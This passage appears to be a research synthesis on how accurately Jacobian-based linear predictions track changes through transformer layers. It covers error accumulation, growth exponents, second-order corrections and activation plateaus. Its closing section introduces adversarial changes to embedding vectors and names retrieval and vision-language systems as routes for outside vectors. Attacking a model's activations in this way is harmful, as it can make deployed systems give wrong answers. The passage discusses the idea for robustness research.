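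Kramár and colleagues' repair helps less when the change starts at the embedding, because it relies on knowing the new query or key exactly. After an embedding change, the new queries and keys are known exactly only in the first layer, since those in later layers depend on the hidden states the analyst is trying to predict. The analyst could run the first layer exactly and use the Jacobian for the rest, which in GPT-2 Small would take roughly a twelfth of the compute of a full run for each candidate change. This would remove the first layer's error, including the error from saturated heads, but a saturated head in layer 8 would still look insensitive.

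## How a small change and its prediction error travel through the layers

Each later layer transforms the first layer's prediction error along with the change itself and adds a new error. The size of the change and the accuracy of its linear prediction are separate quantities, so the change can shrink with depth while the prediction gets worse, or the reverse. A layer that multiplies every vector by 3 triples a change, but its derivative predicts the result exactly. The layer x → 1.2x − 0.1x³ has slope 1.2 at x = 0, so for a change of 2 the derivative predicts 2.4, but the true result is 1.6. An experimenter who recorded only sizes would see the change shrink but miss that the prediction is 50% too high.

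### How errors combine

Let D_ℓ = I + A_ℓ be the full derivative of layer ℓ at the original input, and let q_ℓ(δ) be the layer's second-order term, which quadruples when δ doubles. For a function F of one number, q(δ) is ½F″δ². For vectors, each entry of q_ℓ(δ) is ½δᵀHδ, where H is the Hessian (matrix of second derivatives) of the corresponding output entry.

A small change δ leaves the first layer as approximately D₁δ + q₁(δ). The second layer multiplies all of this by D₂ and adds a curvature term of its own. Without terms of third order and higher, the result is

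D₂D₁δ + D₂q₁(δ) + q₂(D₁δ)

Here D₂D₁δ is the first-order prediction. The term D₂q₁(δ) is the first layer's error after the second layer's Jacobian has carried it on. The term q₂(D₁δ) is the second layer's own error, which depends on the change as the first layer has already stretched, shrunk or turned it. For L layers, the second-order error is the sum over ℓ from 1 to L of

D_L ⋯ D_{ℓ+1} q_ℓ(D_{ℓ−1} ⋯ D₁δ)

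From right to left, the earlier layers pass the change to layer ℓ, whose curvature produces an error, and the later layers carry that error to the end. The final normalisation counts as one more layer.

A similar rule holds exactly for steps of any size. If e_ℓ is the accumulated remainder after layer ℓ, then

e_ℓ = D_ℓ e_{ℓ−1} + r_ℓ

where r_ℓ is the error that layer ℓ's derivative makes on the true change arriving from the layer before.

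### Ten identical layers

Suppose every layer computes x → 1.2x + 0.1x². The original input is 0, which each layer leaves at 0, so the slope at that point is 1.2 in every layer. A change of 0.1 to the input then grows as follows.

| Layers | Predicted change | True change | Remainder as a share of the true change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.120 | 0.121 | 0.8% |
| 2 | 0.144 | 0.147 | 1.8% |
| 5 | 0.249 | 0.265 | 6.1% |
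| 10 | 0.619 | 0.784 | 21% |

After two layers, the second-order formula gives 1.2 × 0.001 = 0.0012 for the inherited error and 0.1 × 0.12² = 0.00144 for the error added by the second layer. Together they make up nearly all of the remainder. After ten layers, the formula gives 0.134, while the total remainder is 0.164. The difference comes from higher-order terms. The tenth layer contributes about five times as much to the second-order error as the first, because the change is much larger when it reaches the tenth layer.

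In this example, each layer's derivative predicts the layer's output change to within 5% when applied to the true change that the layer receives. These errors build up to 21% because they all have the same sign and every later layer enlarges them.

### When errors cancel or contract

Errors can cancel if a later layer curves the response in the opposite direction. Replacing the second layer with x → 1.2x − x²/12 makes its curvature term about −0.0012, which offsets the inherited error. The true change after two layers is then 0.14398, almost equal to the predicted 0.144. In thousands of dimensions, exact cancellation would require the two error vectors to be equal and opposite in every coordinate. Errors seem more likely to point in unrelated directions. If thirty such errors have equal length and reach the end unamplified, their sum is about √30 ≈ 5.5 times as long as one of them. It would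 be 30 times as long if they all pointed the same way.

Even when each layer contracts the change, the remainder grows relative to it. With a slope of 0.8 in place of 1.2, the remainder peaks at 0.0016 after three layers and falls to 0.0006 after ten. But the change shrinks faster, so the remainder's share of it rises from 1.2% after one layer to 5.5% after ten. The share would level off at about 6%, because the later layers receive changes too small to add much new error.

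### Average growth per layer

To summarise how fast a small change grows, researchers borrow the Lyapunov exponent from the theory of dynamical systems. Over L layers, the finite-time version for a direction δ is

λ = (1/L) ln(‖D_L ⋯ D₁δ‖ / ‖δ‖)

This exponent is the average logarithmic growth per layer, positive if the change grows and negative if it shrinks. Using the largest singular value of the whole product instead of the ratio gives the exponent of the most sensitive direction. For the ten toy layers with slope 1.2, the exponent is ln 1.2 ≈ 0.18. The true change grows at 0.21 per layer. The exponent is lower because it uses only derivatives and ignores the remainder.

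In physics, the exponent usually means the limit of this average over infinitely many steps. A transformer has no such limit. Farid (2026) notes in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* that models have between 6 and about 100 layers, each with its own weights, so nothing defines what further layers would do. Because depth is finite, the exponent also depends on the scale of the embeddings, as gains do. In a 12-layer model, making the embeddings ten times longer would lower the exponent by ln(10)/12 ≈ 0.19, a difference that would shrink to zero over infinitely many steps.

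Looped language models come closer to the textbook case because they apply the same layers repeatedly, but whether a small change grows still depends on the design. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) compared noisy and clean hidden states over successive passes and found that the distance between them grew in models it classes as "carry" loops and shrank in "re-read" loops.

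Farid measured exponents in two ordinary transformers, Pythia-70M with 6 layers and Pythia-160M with 12, at successive stages of training. The exponents describe how a change entering the first layer at all 16 positions of a short text at once affects the whole residual stream after the last layer. In Pythia-160M, training raised the largest exponent from 0.45 to 0.58, so a typical worst-case gain over all 12 layers rose from about 220 to about 1,000.

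Training changed the individual layers far more. Along its most sensitive direction, an average layer of the untrained model stretched a change 1.8 times as much as it lengthened the hidden state, and training raised this factor to almost 9. If each layer's most stretched direction had matched the next layer's most sensitive one, the trained stack would have had a gain in the tens of trillions. Those directions mostly did not line up, so the gain stayed near 1,000. The product of the layers' largest gains is therefore a valid upper bound on the whole network's gain but a nearly useless estimate of it. These results come from eight prompts, and Farid leaves open whether larger models show the same pattern. Islam and colleagues found a gain of 615 over the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.20 per layer, though differences in scale make the comparison rough.

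### Which parts of a layer stretch a change

*Chaos in reason* computed Jacobians for the separate parts of each layer in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model. The largest gains of the feed-forward block and of attention were both above 1 in every layer. The feed-forward block's average squared gain over random directions was also above 1, except in the first few layers, and both of the block's gains rose towards the end of the network. Attention's largest gain grew roughly with the square root of the number of tokens, faster than the fourth-root growth that Castin and colleagues measured in BERT and GPT-2.

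These gains describe what a block adds to the stream, not what leaves the layer. If a block has derivative A, the squared length of the combined change is

‖δ + Aδ‖² = ‖δ‖² + ‖Aδ‖² + 2δᵀAδ

The last term is negative when the block's response opposes the change. If a block responds to a change of length 1 with a vector of length 1.5, the total can have any length from 0.5 to 2.5. The feed-forward gains can therefore rise towards the end of the network while an actual change shrinks there, as *Chaos in reason* also found.

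### Why measurements of growth disagree

Published measurements disagree about which layers amplify a change. *Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models* (Li, Leng and colleagues, 2025) reports that shallow layers mostly damp a small change and deep layers amplify it. *Chaos in reason* reports almost the opposite. In *Beyond Layer Importance in Layer-wise Sparsity* (2026), which layers amplify a change depends on its size.

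| Source and model | Change | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 40-layer Qwen model | One number in a hidden state, by 0.01 or 1% | Each number one layer later | Mostly smaller in shallow layers, larger in deep ones |
| *Chaos in reason*, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Small random change to one token's embedding | Length of the change after each layer | Grows in the first few layers, then level, then shrinks in the last |
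| *Beyond Layer Importance in Layer-wise Sparsity*, LLaMA-2-7B | Random, 1% of the hidden state, at an early, middle or late layer | Length relative to the hidden state | Grows from the early layer, shrinks from the middle and late ones |
| The same | Random, 0.01% of the hidden state | The same | Grows from all three |

The result of Li and colleagues is the hardest to compare with the others because they judged each entry of the hidden state separately. Their hidden states have 5,120 entries. If a layer turned a change of 1 in one entry into a change of 0.02 in every entry, their method would count every entry as converging, even though the length of the change would have grown from 1 to 0.02 × √5,120 ≈ 1.43. They also illustrate the pattern with a single short prompt, "Cats are animals", and follow the change for only one layer at a time. This is weak evidence for their conclusion that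 language models are chaotic. Positive growth over a limited number of steps wouldn't establish chaos anyway, because the linear layer x → 1.2x also shows it and isn't chaotic.

A change can also grow in absolute size while shrinking relative to the hidden state, because the hidden state grows too. Li and colleagues found that hidden states in the model they studied grew in length by a factor of about 1.32 per layer up to layer 9 and 1.08 per layer from layer 10 to layer 38. A change that grew by a factor of 1.2 per layer throughout would shrink relative to these hidden states up to layer 9 and grow relative to them after that. Relative size is usually the better guide for the prediction error, since each block normalises its input first.

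This distinction doesn't reconcile the other two results, however. If hidden states lengthen with depth, a change of constant absolute length shrinks relative to them. Converting the level middle stretch in *Chaos in reason* to relative units would therefore make it differ even more from the steady relative growth in LLaMA-2-7B at 0.01%. The two results also come from different models, with the changes introduced at different places, and either difference might explain the disagreement.

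Within LLaMA-2-7B, only the step size varied, so it must explain the reversal. Where the linear prediction holds, a change a hundred times smaller has an effect a hundred times smaller, and the growth curve keeps its shape. The curves for 1% and 0.01% have different shapes, so at least one of these changes is outside the linear range. *Beyond Layer Importance in Layer-wise Sparsity* places the larger change outside it and attributes the absorption to nonlinear effects. It attributes the growth of the smaller change to layer Jacobians whose largest gains exceed 1. This second explanation is less convincing, because a random change overlaps little with the most sensitive directions, and in the Pythia models those directions mostly did not line up from layer to layer.

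Rounding could also produce growth at very small steps. When Islam and colleagues tracked steps of 10⁻¹⁰ through the layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, all directions followed similar curves, whatever their singular values, and reached very large apparent gains in the later layers. These steps were far below the rounding error of the experiment's 32-bit arithmetic. A relative change of 0.01% is also below the rounding error of 16-bit arithmetic, so growth at that size is evidence about the model only if the computation used higher precision.

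*Chaos in reason* gives the best evidence that a change to an input embedding can stay in the linear range for many layers. In the middle of the network, the length of the change was proportional to the initial radius raised to the power 0.993 ± 0.007, where an exact linear response gives 1. The relation failed only at very small radii, where 16-bit rounding limited how small the change could get. This test measures only length, so the change could still point in a different direction from the one the Jacobian predicts. The fit also excludes the last layers, where the change shrinks.

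The effect of a change depends on its type as well as its size. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) moved hidden states a distance of 5.0, either by rotating them or by rescaling them. By the final layer, the rotated states were 123.8 from their original values and the rescaled states were 38.9 away. The paper attributes this gap to attention responding to direction while normalisation absorbs part of a change in length. But if a model normalises only the input of each block, rescaling the states at a single layer leaves every later update unchanged, and the difference should stay at 5.0 until the final normalisation. The growth to 38.9 must therefore have another source, such as interventions at more than one layer.

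All of these are small changes to vectors. *How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu et al., 2026) instead tracks typos and word substitutions through GPT-2, but it measures their effect with a similarity score, which doesn't give a growth factor.

### Neighbouring layers that oppose each other

A change can also shrink because the next layer systematically removes part of it. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured the cosine similarity between the updates that different layers add to the residual stream. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. Over about 100,000 tokens, the updates of adjacent layers had an average similarity of about −0.2, while updates from layers further apart were mostly perpendicular or slightly aligned.

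A similarity of −0.2 is large in 4,096 dimensions. When Patrawala and colleagues paired updates from different tokens in Llama 3.1 8B, the similarity averaged almost exactly zero, with a standard deviation of 0.03. Five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, showed the opposition, mostly in the first two-thirds of their layers. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not. In OLMo 7B, the opposition was absent after 5% of training but present by 21%, so the architecture alone does not produce it.

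The researchers then tested whether one layer's update causes the next layer to oppose it. They added α times that update to the next layer's input. For α between −1 and 1, the opposition strengthened roughly in proportion to α, which is good evidence of a direct response. Above α = 2, it began to weaken. They suggest that a layer writes several candidate features and the next layer removes those that don't fit the context, but they did not test this.

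To see what the next layer removes, they computed A, the derivative of its update, and took the eigenvectors of the symmetric matrix ½(A + Aᵀ). An eigenvalue of −1 means the layer cancels the component of a change along that eigenvector, and a positive eigenvalue means the layer strengthens it. They looked at the fifty eigenvectors along which the earlier update was largest, which together accounted for at least 15% of its variance. The eigenvalues clustered near −1 and +0.5, so the next layer erases some parts of the update and reinforces others. For neighbouring layers without the opposition, the eigenvalues clustered near 0.

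The Jacobian includes this correction, so the first-order prediction does too. The correction can therefore shrink a change considerably and leave it predictable. This differs from the absorption of 1% changes in LLaMA-2-7B, which disappeared at smaller steps.

An eigenvalue of −1 doesn't guarantee that a change shrinks, though, because the symmetric matrix describes only the part of the response that lies along the change. If A = [−1 −3; 3 −1], the symmetric matrix has an eigenvalue of −1 in every direction, but a change of (1, 0) leaves the layer as (0, 3), which is three times as long as the original change and perpendicular to it.

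### Why accuracy in one layer is not enough

Patrawala and colleagues also checked how accurately the Jacobian predicts a layer's response. In 46 randomly chosen cases, they scaled one layer's update by 1 + α and compared the predicted change in the next layer's update with the true change. For α between −0.1 and 0.1, the error was consistently around 5% of the true change. If curvature were the only source of error, this percentage would shrink in proportion to α, so a steady 5% suggests that rounding or some other numerical error contributes.

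This accuracy is adequate for their purpose, which was to find the directions that one layer corrects. It is much weaker evidence about the accuracy of a prediction from the input embeddings to a late hidden state, partly because the correction shrinks the change and so makes the error larger relative to what remains. Suppose a change of length 1 enters a layer and the layer's update adds −0.9 in the same direction, leaving 0.1. A 5% error in predicting that response is 0.045, which is 45% of what remains.

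Later layers can also magnify an error more than they magnify the change. Suppose the true change after one layer is (1, 0.01) and the prediction is (1, 0), an error of 1%. If the next layer multiplies the first coordinate by 0.1 and the second by 10, the true change becomes (0.1, 0.1) and the prediction (0.1, 0). The error is now 71% of the true change, although the second layer is exactly linear and testing it alone would show no error.

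Even without such effects, a one-layer figure barely constrains the total error. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers. If each layer's derivative captured 95% of the true change and every error had the same sign, as in the toy example, the prediction for the whole stack would be 0.95³² ≈ 19% of the true change, an error of 81%. If the errors pointed in unrelated directions and the layers carried them on unamplified, the total error would be about 5% × √32 ≈ 28%. If the errors cancelled, the total could be close to zero. The check also covered only changes along the previous layer's own update, but a change that starts in an embedding can reach a late layer in a different direction and at a larger relative size.

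*On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models* (Yoo, 2026) tests how an approximation error in one layer affects the output. Yoo replaced a single layer with a simpler map that treats each token separately, then ran the remaining layers as usual. The map was fitted to similar hidden states and is not a Jacobian. In four Pythia models, tokens with larger errors at the replaced layer also tended to have larger changes in the output distribution, with average rank correlations from 0.80 to 0.91. In DistilGPT2, the correlation was only 0.32. In a separate comparison, the correlation was 0.80 where the errors of the fitted linear maps averaged 18%, and 0.06 where they averaged 62%. One-layer accuracy can therefore help rank cases when errors are small, but it cannot replace comparing the full Jacobian's prediction with a full run of the model.

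## How large a change the linear prediction can bear

Comparing a prediction with a full run of the model shows how accurate the prediction is for one step. Repeating the comparison with longer steps in the same direction gives the linear range for that direction, the largest step for which the remainder stays below a stated share of the true change.

### A test for the linear range

The test needs an input x, a direction v of length 1, an output quantity to measure, and a tolerance such as 10%. The analyst computes Jv once, then runs the model at step lengths t, doubling t each time. The predicted change is tJv and the true change is f(x + tv) − f(x). The linear range ends where the difference between them first exceeds the tolerance. Agreement at larger t doesn't count, because a curve can bend away from its tangent and cross it again by chance.

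The comparison has to cover angle as well as size. If ρ is the predicted length divided by the true length, and θ is the angle between the two changes, the law of cosines gives

(remainder / true change)² = 1 + ρ² − 2ρ cos θ

If the predicted and true changes have the same length but the angle between them is 30°, the remainder is 52% as long as the true change, yet a test that compared only lengths would detect no error. Keeping the remainder within 10% of the true change's length requires an angle of at most about 6°.

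Doubling the step also tests whether the Jacobian is correct. As long as curvature causes most of the prediction error, the error should quadruple with each doubling. If it only doubles, the Jacobian is probably wrong.

### Why no single radius describes a model

The earlier two-layer toy model has outputs a + ab + a³ and b + a². Its linear range at 10% tolerance depends on the step's starting point and direction.

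| Input (a, b) | Number changed | Gain | Linear range |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2) | a | 3 | 0.30 |
| (1, 2) | a | 6.3 | 0.21 |
| (10, 2) | a | 304 | 1.1 |
| (1, 2) | b | 1.4 | unlimited |

Changing b alone gives an exact prediction at any distance because both outputs are linear in b. Among the other three cases, the input with by far the largest gain also has the longest range. For a small tolerance τ, the range is roughly

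t ≈ 2τ × gain / curvature

where the curvature is the length of the output's second derivative along v. A sensitive direction can therefore be a very predictable one.

The linear range also depends on the output quantity. In the example where "Mary" leads "John" by 3 logits, the linear prediction of the change in the probability of "Mary" is off by more than 10% once the lead has fallen by 0.23, even if the Jacobian predicts the logits perfectly. The linear range is zero for the KL divergence because its first-order prediction is always zero.

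*Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (2026) reports an experiment with small changes to hidden states. Adding the second-order term made almost no difference to the prediction for cross-entropy, which is minus the log-probability of the correct next word. The prediction for the KL divergence, however, consisted entirely of the second-order term.

A statement such as "the model is linear up to a radius of 0.1" is incomplete because the radius depends on the input, the direction of the change and the output being measured. A useful report gives the distribution of radii over many inputs and directions for one named output.

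### The second-order correction

The second-order correction adds the leading curvature term to the prediction. For a score M that depends on an activation a, the estimate becomes

M(a + δ) − M(a) ≈ ∇M·δ + ½δᵀHδ

With 4,096 numbers in the activation, the Hessian H has about 16.8 million entries, but the formula needs only the single number δᵀHδ. A first backward pass gives the gradient, whose dot product with δ is the slope along the step. A second backward pass differentiates that slope to give the Hessian-vector product Hδ, and the dot product of Hδ with δ gives δᵀHδ. In timings by Zhang and Wang, this took about 2.8 times as long as computing the gradient alone. Their method applies to a single score. For a hidden state, differentiating the Jacobian-vector product once more along δ gives the curvature term for all entries at once.

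The size of the correction relative to the prediction gives their reliability score:

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2|∇M·δ|)

A small R suggests that the linear estimate is sound, while an R near 1 suggests that curvature could double the predicted change or cancel it. R gives the error as a fraction of the predicted change, whereas the linear range uses the error as a fraction of the true change. If the quadratic term accounted for all of the error, R = 0.3 would mean an error of 23% of the true change when the linear and quadratic terms have the same sign, and 43% when they have opposite signs.

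The score R becomes misleading when the linear prediction is close to zero. If the linear term is 0.0001 and the quadratic term is 0.001, R is 10, although the effect may be too small to matter. R is undefined when the linear term is exactly zero, as it is in every null direction. Zhang and Wang recommend looking at the absolute error in such cases.

Their results suggest that this accounts for much of the score's difficulty in practice. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the estimates it flagged were that bad. A randomly chosen bad estimate had a higher score than a randomly chosen good one 70% of the time. When they excluded the quarter of cases with the smallest true effects, this figure rose above 97% in every model they evaluated.

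The quadratic term leaves out higher-order effects. If L₃ is the fastest rate at which the Hessian changes along the path, these effects add up to at most L₃‖δ‖³/6. Zhang and Wang estimated L₃ for attention heads by computing Hessian-vector products at three points on each path. The resulting bound held in 82% of cases in GPT-2, where it was typically 3.4 times the actual error, and in 95% of cases in Gemma-2-2B, where it was typically 7.6 times the actual error. Three points can miss the place where the Hessian changes fastest, so the bound is only an estimate and can fail.

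In GPT-2, the failures were concentrated in the first layer, where the typical L₃ was several hundred times as large as in the last. This is a bad sign for linear predictions from input embeddings, since changes to the embeddings pass through every layer, including the first. Gemma-2-2B showed no such trend with depth.

### What the correction gains in real models

Zhang and Wang compared attribution patching with activation patching in models from GPT-2 Small to the 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2, using the log-probability of the correct next token as the score. The second prompt in each pair either swapped names, as in the John and Mary sentences, or had a random token in the third position. For Pythia-410M, the median error depended a lot on where the change was made.

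| Activation changed | Error of linear estimate | Error after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Attention head output | 4.1% | 1.1% |
| Neuron, after its nonlinear function | 4.3% | 4.0% |
| Neuron, before its nonlinear function | 35% | 12% |
| Whole residual stream | 45% | 14% |

The residual stream is the closest of these to an input embedding, and its figures in GPT-2 Small were nearly the same (42% and 14%). Both are medians over all layers, so they don't isolate changes made at the input.

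A neuron's own curve is a poor substitute for the second derivative of the whole network when predicting the error. Zhang and Wang compared the second derivative of each neuron's activation function with that of the final score. In three model families, the score's second derivative was between 2 and 66 times as large, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). The ratio is hard to interpret because the two quantities have different units, since a neuron's output is multiplied by a further slope before it affects the score. The near-zero correlation is more informative. A neuron on a straight part of its own curve can still have a short linear range because of what later layers do with its output.

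The correction improved the estimate for one head in layer 4 of GPT-2 but left it too low. The head's true effect on the name-swap prompts was 0.765, the seventh largest of 144 heads. The linear estimate was 0.174, which ranked the head 27th. The correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The reliability score was 1.32, a clear warning, but the corrected estimate was still about half the true effect.

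### Several small steps

A second-order correction can also make an estimate worse. Zhang and Wang therefore tried splitting the change into K equal steps and computing a new gradient and curvature term at the start of each. Their bound on the error shrinks in proportion to 1/K². The next table compares this method with integrated gradients along the same path. Each error is averaged over the five heads with the largest true effects and given as a share of the range of true effects.

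| Model and task | Linear | One corrected step | Five corrected steps | Integrated gradients, 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | not run |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% | 63.9% |

In the third row, the correction overshoots, and adding a third-order term didn't help either. A Taylor series can fail beyond a certain distance, however many terms it includes. For example, when the lead of "Mary" falls from 3 to −3, her log-probability falls by exactly 3. The series around the starting point gives falls of 0.28, 1.10, 2.57, 4.35 and 5.56 with one to five terms, so the fourth term overshoots the correct value and the fifth increases the error.

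*Ghosts of Softmax* (2026) derives a limit of this kind for training steps, which change a model's weights. If the logits change linearly, the series for the cross-entropy is guaranteed to converge only for steps shorter than π/Δ, where Δ is the difference between the fastest and slowest rates of change among the logits. The same algebra applies to an input change that moves the logits linearly. With two candidate words and a starting lead of 3, the exact limit is √(3² + π²) ≈ 4.3, so reducing the lead by 6 exceeds it. Two corrected steps of 3 predict a fall of 2.97 in log-probability, because the second series starts closer to the endpoint.

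With ten backward passes each, integrated gradients and the multi-step correction performed about equally well. They tied on seven of nine tasks, and the multi-step method won the other two. Zhang and Wang report that five corrected steps beat integrated gradients with 35 points on the Pythia name task, by 18.0% to 18.5%. This is weak evidence that the multi-step method is more efficient, because integrated gradients did even better with only 10 points.

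Integrated gradients should recover the true effect exactly with enough points, but its error stayed near 18% on this task, and near 64% on the factual task with 10 points. The multi-step correction levelled off at almost the same values. Something other than curvature along the path probably contributes to these errors, such as a mismatch between the estimated quantity and the measured one. The large errors in the last two rows are therefore poor evidence of how nonlinear the models are.

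The multi-step method has a clearer advantage when there are many components to assess. Integrated gradients needs separate passes for each head, which would take about 25 days per task on one graphics card for the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B. This advantage disappears when only one embedding is altered. One gradient serves every candidate replacement at a position, but each candidate needs its own Hessian-vector product, which takes more compute than running the model on that candidate. The correction can still show how curved the response is.

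### Damaged prompts

Random tokens and swapped names are only two kinds of change. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, studied prompts with deleted, replaced or misspelled words, or with added irrelevant sentences, that kept the same right answer. They compared the changed prompts that a model still answered correctly with those it got wrong. They ran this test on four pretrained models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Their other models included small attention-only transformers trained on number sequences.

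The experiment changed the hidden state at the last position of a chosen layer, moving it a fraction α of the way from its value on the clean prompt to its value on the damaged one, with α equal to 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. Every other position kept its clean value. The true change in the correct answer's logit was then compared with the change predicted by the gradient at the clean state.

At α = 0.25, the predictions were close both for prompts the model got right and for those it got wrong. At α = 1, the errors were much larger for the prompts it got wrong, and the paper gives several figures for how much larger. For the pretrained models, it reports a ratio that grows from about 2 at α = 0.25 to about 4 at α = 1. It also reports a ratio of about 8, and one of 6 to 8 at the final layer. The conclusion attributes the 6 to 8 to the small arithmetic models, but the main text is less clear, because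 it gives the figure of 8 while discussing the pretrained models. Lines fitted to the error against what appears to be the distance moved were 3.4 to 4.3 times as steep for failed prompts in three pretrained models and 8.9 times as steep in Gemma 4. These slopes support a typical ratio of about 4 for pretrained models.

The ratio's growth with α does not establish Garg and Beck's claim that the failed prompts encounter more curvature and do not merely move the state further. If both groups had purely quadratic errors, the ratio would stay constant however much their curvatures differed. A longer path along the same curve can also make the ratio grow. If the error at distance s is s² + s³, a path of length 2 has 4.8 times the error of a path of length 1 a quarter of the way along, and 6 times the error at the end. The errors are also absolute amounts, and prompts that lose the right answer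 are likely to have larger changes in that answer's logit anyway. The experiment does show that the linear prediction often holds for a quarter of the way to a damaged state and fails before the end.

The errors also grew with the layer number. A likely reason is that the damage affects the last position little in the early layers. The final token is usually intact, and attention brings in information from the damaged words layer by layer. By the late layers, the state at this position largely determines the answer, so swapping it has a greater effect. The growth is not error accumulated from the embeddings. Each layer was a separate test that started from an exact hidden state, and a change at a late layer has fewer nonlinear steps left to pass through.

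Garg and Beck also trained their ten-layer model further on sequences with half the numbers damaged. After this training, its accuracy fell to 50% at a damage rate of 90%, up from 40%, and its linearisation error per unit of distance was lower. Robustness and linearity improved together, but the experiment doesn't show that one caused the other.

### Plateaus and boundaries

Some responses stay small over a large range of changes to the state and then shift abruptly. Researchers call the flat part an activation plateau or a stable region. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) described plateaus in GPT-2. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024), Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues measured where these plateaus end. They changed the state at the last position after the first layer in steps of 0.5 and read the hidden state after the last layer. The states they changed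 typically had a length of about 56.

As the distance from the starting state grew, the output changed slowly and linearly at first, then sharply. The change was steepest at an average distance of about 21 when moving towards the state from another real prompt, and about 26 when moving towards a random point with the same overall statistics. Individual cases varied by about 5 in either direction. The initial plateau was more pronounced around real states than around random ones. A change small enough for the linear prediction to hold for one prompt and direction could therefore be too large for another.

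In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) interpolated between the hidden states of two prompts that differed only in their last word, again taken after the first layer at the last position, and measured how far the final hidden state moved. In Qwen2-0.5B, this distance grew almost linearly between two similar prompts, "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust". Between two dissimilar prompts, ending "the street was very" and "the street was in", it stayed nearly flat, jumped, and went flat again. The contrast between similar and dissimilar pairs was smaller in larger Qwen2 models.

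On 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jump was sharper in larger models and after more training, while untrained models responded almost linearly. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models but not in Gemma. Moving between two dissimilar prompts typically crossed one boundary, even though hundreds or thousands of the model's internal gates changed sign. Counting sign changes is therefore a poor way to estimate how far a linear prediction will hold.

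In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether some directions reach the boundary sooner than the response to other directions would suggest. They rotated the hidden state at layer 2 while keeping its length fixed, read the state at the second-to-last layer, and recorded the angle at which the response passed a threshold. To find a direction that represents gender, for example, they averaged the differences between the states for pairs such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They then tested pairs of such directions and mixtures of the two directions in each pair.

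If r₁ and r₂ are the components of the step along the two directions, each divided by the step needed to reach the threshold in that direction alone, they fitted the boundary to

|r₁|ᵖ + |r₂|ᵖ = 1

With p = 2, the boundary is an ellipse, and a mixture reaches it as easily as either pure direction. With p above 2, the boundary bulges outwards, so mixtures have to go further to reach it. The median p was about 2.3 for the meaningful directions and about 2.0 for random ones. For the meaningful directions, p was above 2 in all six models tested, including Gemma-2-9B, which was an exception earlier but had clear plateaus here.

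At p = 2.3, an even mixture has to go only about 5% further than at p = 2. This small difference still matters for the theory. The Jacobian predicts a length of ‖Jδ‖ for each step, and steps of equal predicted length always form an ellipse or its higher-dimensional equivalent, so no pullback metric can reproduce a boundary with p above 2. The Jacobian can still be right for small steps, because the threshold was half of the smaller of the two directions' maximum responses, which is probably well outside the linear range.

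Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim interpret the result as a sign of error correction. On this view, a model that represents more features than it has dimensions must suppress small accidental overlaps between them while still responding to a real feature. They acknowledge other explanations, such as general robustness acquired in training or a tendency to pull unusual states back towards typical ones. The measurements are better evidence that the model treats directions unequally than they are for any particular explanation of why it does.

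### How a small Jacobian hides a nearby boundary

Inside a plateau, the linear prediction can be accurate without indicating how the function behaves just outside it. For example, the function f(a, b) = 0.05a + sigmoid(20(b − 1)) is almost flat around (0, 0) but rises steeply near b = 1. If a and b increase together, the results are as follows.

| Increase in both a and b | Predicted change | True change | Remainder as a share of the true change |
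|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.2% |
| 0.7 | 0.035 | 0.037 | 7% |
| 0.9 | 0.045 | 0.164 | 73% |
| 1.5 | 0.075 | 1.075 | 93% |

For the step of 1.5, the reliability score is about 0.00001, too small to indicate a problem, because the second derivative at the start is as uninformative as the first. Zhang and Wang's cubic bound would help only if one of the sampled points happened to fall near the rise.

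The Jacobian also gives the wrong ranking of the two directions for a change of 1.5. Raising b alone by that amount changes the output 13 times as much as raising a alone does, even though the slope along a at the origin is about a million times the slope along b.

If the direction is known, running the model once at the full step shows the jump. Finding an unknown direction requires searching away from the starting point. Mack and Turner's 2024 method, which Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim used to find some of their directions, looks for the direction in which a step of finite length changes a later hidden state most. In the toy function, the slope along b at b = 0.9 is already 2.1, about forty times the slope along a, so gradients computed there point towards the boundary.

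## Small continuous changes chosen by an adversary

The Jacobian is most useful to an adversary who can change the input vectors slightly and in any direction. A robustness test fixes a set of permitted changes, such as all those of length at most ε, and searches for one that makes the model give a wrong answer. A classifier's robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that it classifies correctly under every permitted change. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) point out in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that published figures are only upper bounds, because nobody can try every change. The figures count the inputs on which known attacks failed, and a stronger attack might succeed on some of them.

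### Who can make such changes

Chat users can supply only vectors from the embedding table, but developers can add any vector to an embedding when they stress-test their own models. *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (Fort, 2023) names two kinds of system that also accept vectors from outside the table. Some retrieval systems insert documents as vectors instead of text, so whoever runs the retrieval controls those vectors. Vision-language models convert an image into vectors and place them among the text embeddings.

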